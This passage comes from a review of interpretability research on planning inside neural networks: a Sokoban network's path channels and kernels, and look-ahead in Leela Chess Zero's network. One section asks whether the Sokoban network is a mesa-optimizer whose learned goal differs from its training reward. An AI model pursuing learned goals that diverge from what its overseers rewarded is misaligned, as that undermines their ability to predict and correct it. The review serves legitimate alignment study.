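2. **Extending.** Small grids of weights called kernels copy each mark to the next square. One kernel works forward from the box and marks 2 and then 3, while another works backward from the target and marks 5 and then 4. After two rounds the marks cover squares 1 to 6 and the path is complete. Working from one end would take five rounds.
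3. **Pruning.** If there is a wall on square 4, that square gets a negative value. The same kernels that extend paths also spread negative values, so the marks on 3, 2 and 1 weaken in turn.
4. **Competing.** On an open board, a box may have one route that starts to the right and another that starts downwards. The channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the stronger mark suppresses the weaker one.

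Other kernels turn a path by copying a mark from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so the network normally turns a path only when it can't continue straight.

On a 20 × 20 level, the researchers observed the network correct a planning mistake. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The negative value at the second wall spread back along the path and weakened the straight branch, so the other branch replaced it at the junction and joined the path from the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

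They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which a mark had lost more than half its strength right after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% of cases in the channels for the next ten or so moves. In the channels for nearer moves, negative values also come from the competition between directions and from rules for avoiding dead ends.

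The separate channels for distant moves let the network store plans for two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, where it doesn't compete with the earlier push, and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

The competition also answers the question the 2024 study left open, by showing that the network does hold alternatives at the same time. On a level with two equally good routes, both appear in the activations at first, and after a step or two the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. The mechanism that chooses between routes is therefore visible in the network's weights.

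The worker's path mostly follows from the boxes' paths. To push a box down, the worker must stand one square above it, so a "worker down" channel copies a "push down" channel shifted up by one square. Other kernels find the way from the worker to the box. Four channels then pick out the next move at the worker's square, and four more spread it over the whole board for the output.

### How much the network depends on these channels

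To measure how much the stored plan matters, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This removes only the memory and leaves short calculations intact.

| Channels without memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
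| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row shows that the difference isn't just due to the larger number of path channels. The network still solves many levels without a stored plan, possibly because it can rebuild enough of the plan from the board before each move.

The researchers also changed channel values to make the network take a different action, and compared the results with those of the earlier probes.

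| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the worker's square | 98.9% |
| Push and worker channels together | 88.1% |
| Push channels | 86.3% |
| Worker channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for pushes | 82.5% |
| Probe for the worker's steps | 20.7% |

The top two rows provide little evidence about planning, since those channels hold a decision the network has already made. For pushes, the channels score less than four points above the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The gain is larger for the worker's steps, but the worker channels matter only when the worker isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.

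These findings all come from one network. In four others trained from different starting weights, an automatic method found similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of the four showed the same pattern of competition. In the main network, the competition appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

### Stretching the paths

The extension kernels also explain a failure that had puzzled the researchers. In 2024 they had replaced the part of the network that outputs moves, which only fits 10 × 10 boards, with a simple one that works at any size. The network could then solve zigzag corridors on boards of up to 15 × 15, but not on larger ones, however much time it had. In the network's activations, marks fade as a path gets longer, because training on small boards had only made the kernels strong enough for short paths.

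Multiplying the weights that maintain the stored values by 1.2 raised the limit for zigzags to 25 × 25. The network had failed on the level with the two walls at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40, but with stronger weights it solved that level at sizes up to 40 × 40. The factor used for the 40 × 40 level was probably 1.2. The main text of the 2025 paper gives 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop on a level of that size at 1.4. Pruning stops working properly when the weights are too strong.

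This is good evidence for the account of the mechanism, because the account led to a weight change that fixed a specific failure. The result also shows that the network's method has a limited range, and that a better factor only moves the limit.

### Comparison with compiled backward search

The kernel that works backward from a target performs a kind of goal regression. Pushing a box right from square 6 puts it on square 7, so the goal "a box on 7" becomes "a box on 6". The push also requires the worker to be on 5 and 7 to be empty. Mao and colleagues' compiled search would carry all three preconditions back as a set, whereas the path channel records only the push from 6.

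On a straight path, dropping the worker's position does no harm, because the push from 5 to 6 leaves the worker on 5, where the next push needs it. At a turn, the worker has to walk around the box and may not have room, so the network's worker channels have to compute separately whether it can. The requirement that a square be empty is also harder to handle when another box may block the square at one time and be gone later.

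| | Compiled backward search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | The goal | Targets, boxes and the worker |
| Carries back | Whole sets of required facts | Single pushes |
| Alternatives | Keeps them all | Suppresses the weaker ones |
| Finds a plan if one exists | Yes, with enough layers and breadth | Often |
| Shortest plan | Yes | Usually takes the route that connects first |

The network saves a lot of storage by keeping numbers only for single squares and not for groups of objects, but it is no longer guaranteed to find a solution when one exists. With the simplified output, it solved 221 of 486 levels from outside collections that fit the original board size, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both directions.

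A small network can do well at Sokoban even though no known small policy always works. The network sometimes fails, but it only has to solve most levels on small boards with four boxes, and it can keep planning between moves. Many of these levels may also mainly require finding a route for each box.

The harder part of Sokoban is deciding which box to move first and how far, as in the earlier puzzle where one box had to go further up the shaft to make room for another. The 2025 paper explains this part least. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves on to a second and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know what determines when it switches. They also report that moving the worker by one square can change the plan for no apparent reason. The extension kernels therefore explain well how the network plans routes, but they don't explain how it coordinates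 several boxes.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues worried that its goal could differ from the one its training rewarded. The 2025 paper describes a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning.

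The network meets both that description and the earlier definition of planning. It represents several routes, tests whether each connects a box to a target, and chooses based on the result. The low-confidence 2024 finding against search is therefore no longer a strong objection, at least for routes.

The case is weaker for an explicit objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires. Taufeeque and colleagues point to the path channels, which they compare to a learned value function because positive and negative information spreads along a path and the network selects the higher value. But these values don't measure how well a route scores on the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every move.

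The network normally prefers short routes only because they connect sooner. The same researchers showed this by giving it two partly finished routes for a box, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route because its marks were stronger when they arrived. When the longer route was missing three squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

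Taufeeque and colleagues present this as a harmless difference between the learned goal and the reward. It could equally mean that the network stores no preference about length, and that its apparent preference is a side effect of how fast marks spread. The same doubt arose with parallel reachability.

A more direct test would change the channels and input signals that represent a target, so that the network represents it in a different place while the real board stays the same. If the paths regrew towards the false target and the worker pushed a box there, that would show that the network's representation of the goal directs its planning. The weights already show a learned search for routes to targets. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is reasonable under the loose description and debatable under the strict one.

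### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combines a neural network with an ordinary search program that tries out moves and replies. The network learns to predict the moves that such a search prefers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. With only one forward pass per move, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

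They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, because the rook lands there on the third move.

The researchers made a small change to each puzzle that affected the right move, then ran the network on the original puzzle while copying in activations from the changed one, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations of the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had changed, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

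Part of this information travels through a single attention head in layer 12, which links the third move's destination to the first's. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search, because they followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that have two about equally good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. He also found traces of the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh.

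We would expect that result if the network weighs two lines against each other, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a search in chess has to consider the opponent's replies, but the square of a reply had no significant direct effect in any of Cruz's groups of puzzles unless it was also the square of one of the player's own moves. (Probes do find some information about the replies, and in these puzzles the reply is often obvious.) Second, the head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, especially when checkmate follows. A network that had learned many patterns of this kind, such as "give up the knight, then mate with the rook", would also depend on the square where the rook lands. Cruz acknowledges that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

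In these experiments, information flows from a later move to an earlier one, but nothing resembles the compiled backward search. Nobody has yet traced how the chess network works out the later move, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues did trace how a network works out paths in Sokoban.

### Right moves that the network discards

Leela's network can also favor the right move in an earlier layer and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output layer to the activations of earlier layers to see which move it would play if it stopped at each one. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer preferred the right move but the full network didn't. In 87% of them, the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead.

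The look-ahead appears to work normally in these puzzles. The third move's square has the same unusually large influence, and a probe predicts the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63% of cases, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, and only the final feed-forward layer replaces it.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the discarded puzzles. This supports their explanation, but the figure probably overstates how often this preference was the only cause. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so favouring aggressive moves will produce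 some of them even when the network had not already found them.

The layer that discards these solutions improves the network's play in most other positions. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network had a rating of 2268, and the version without the last layer had a rating of 1670.
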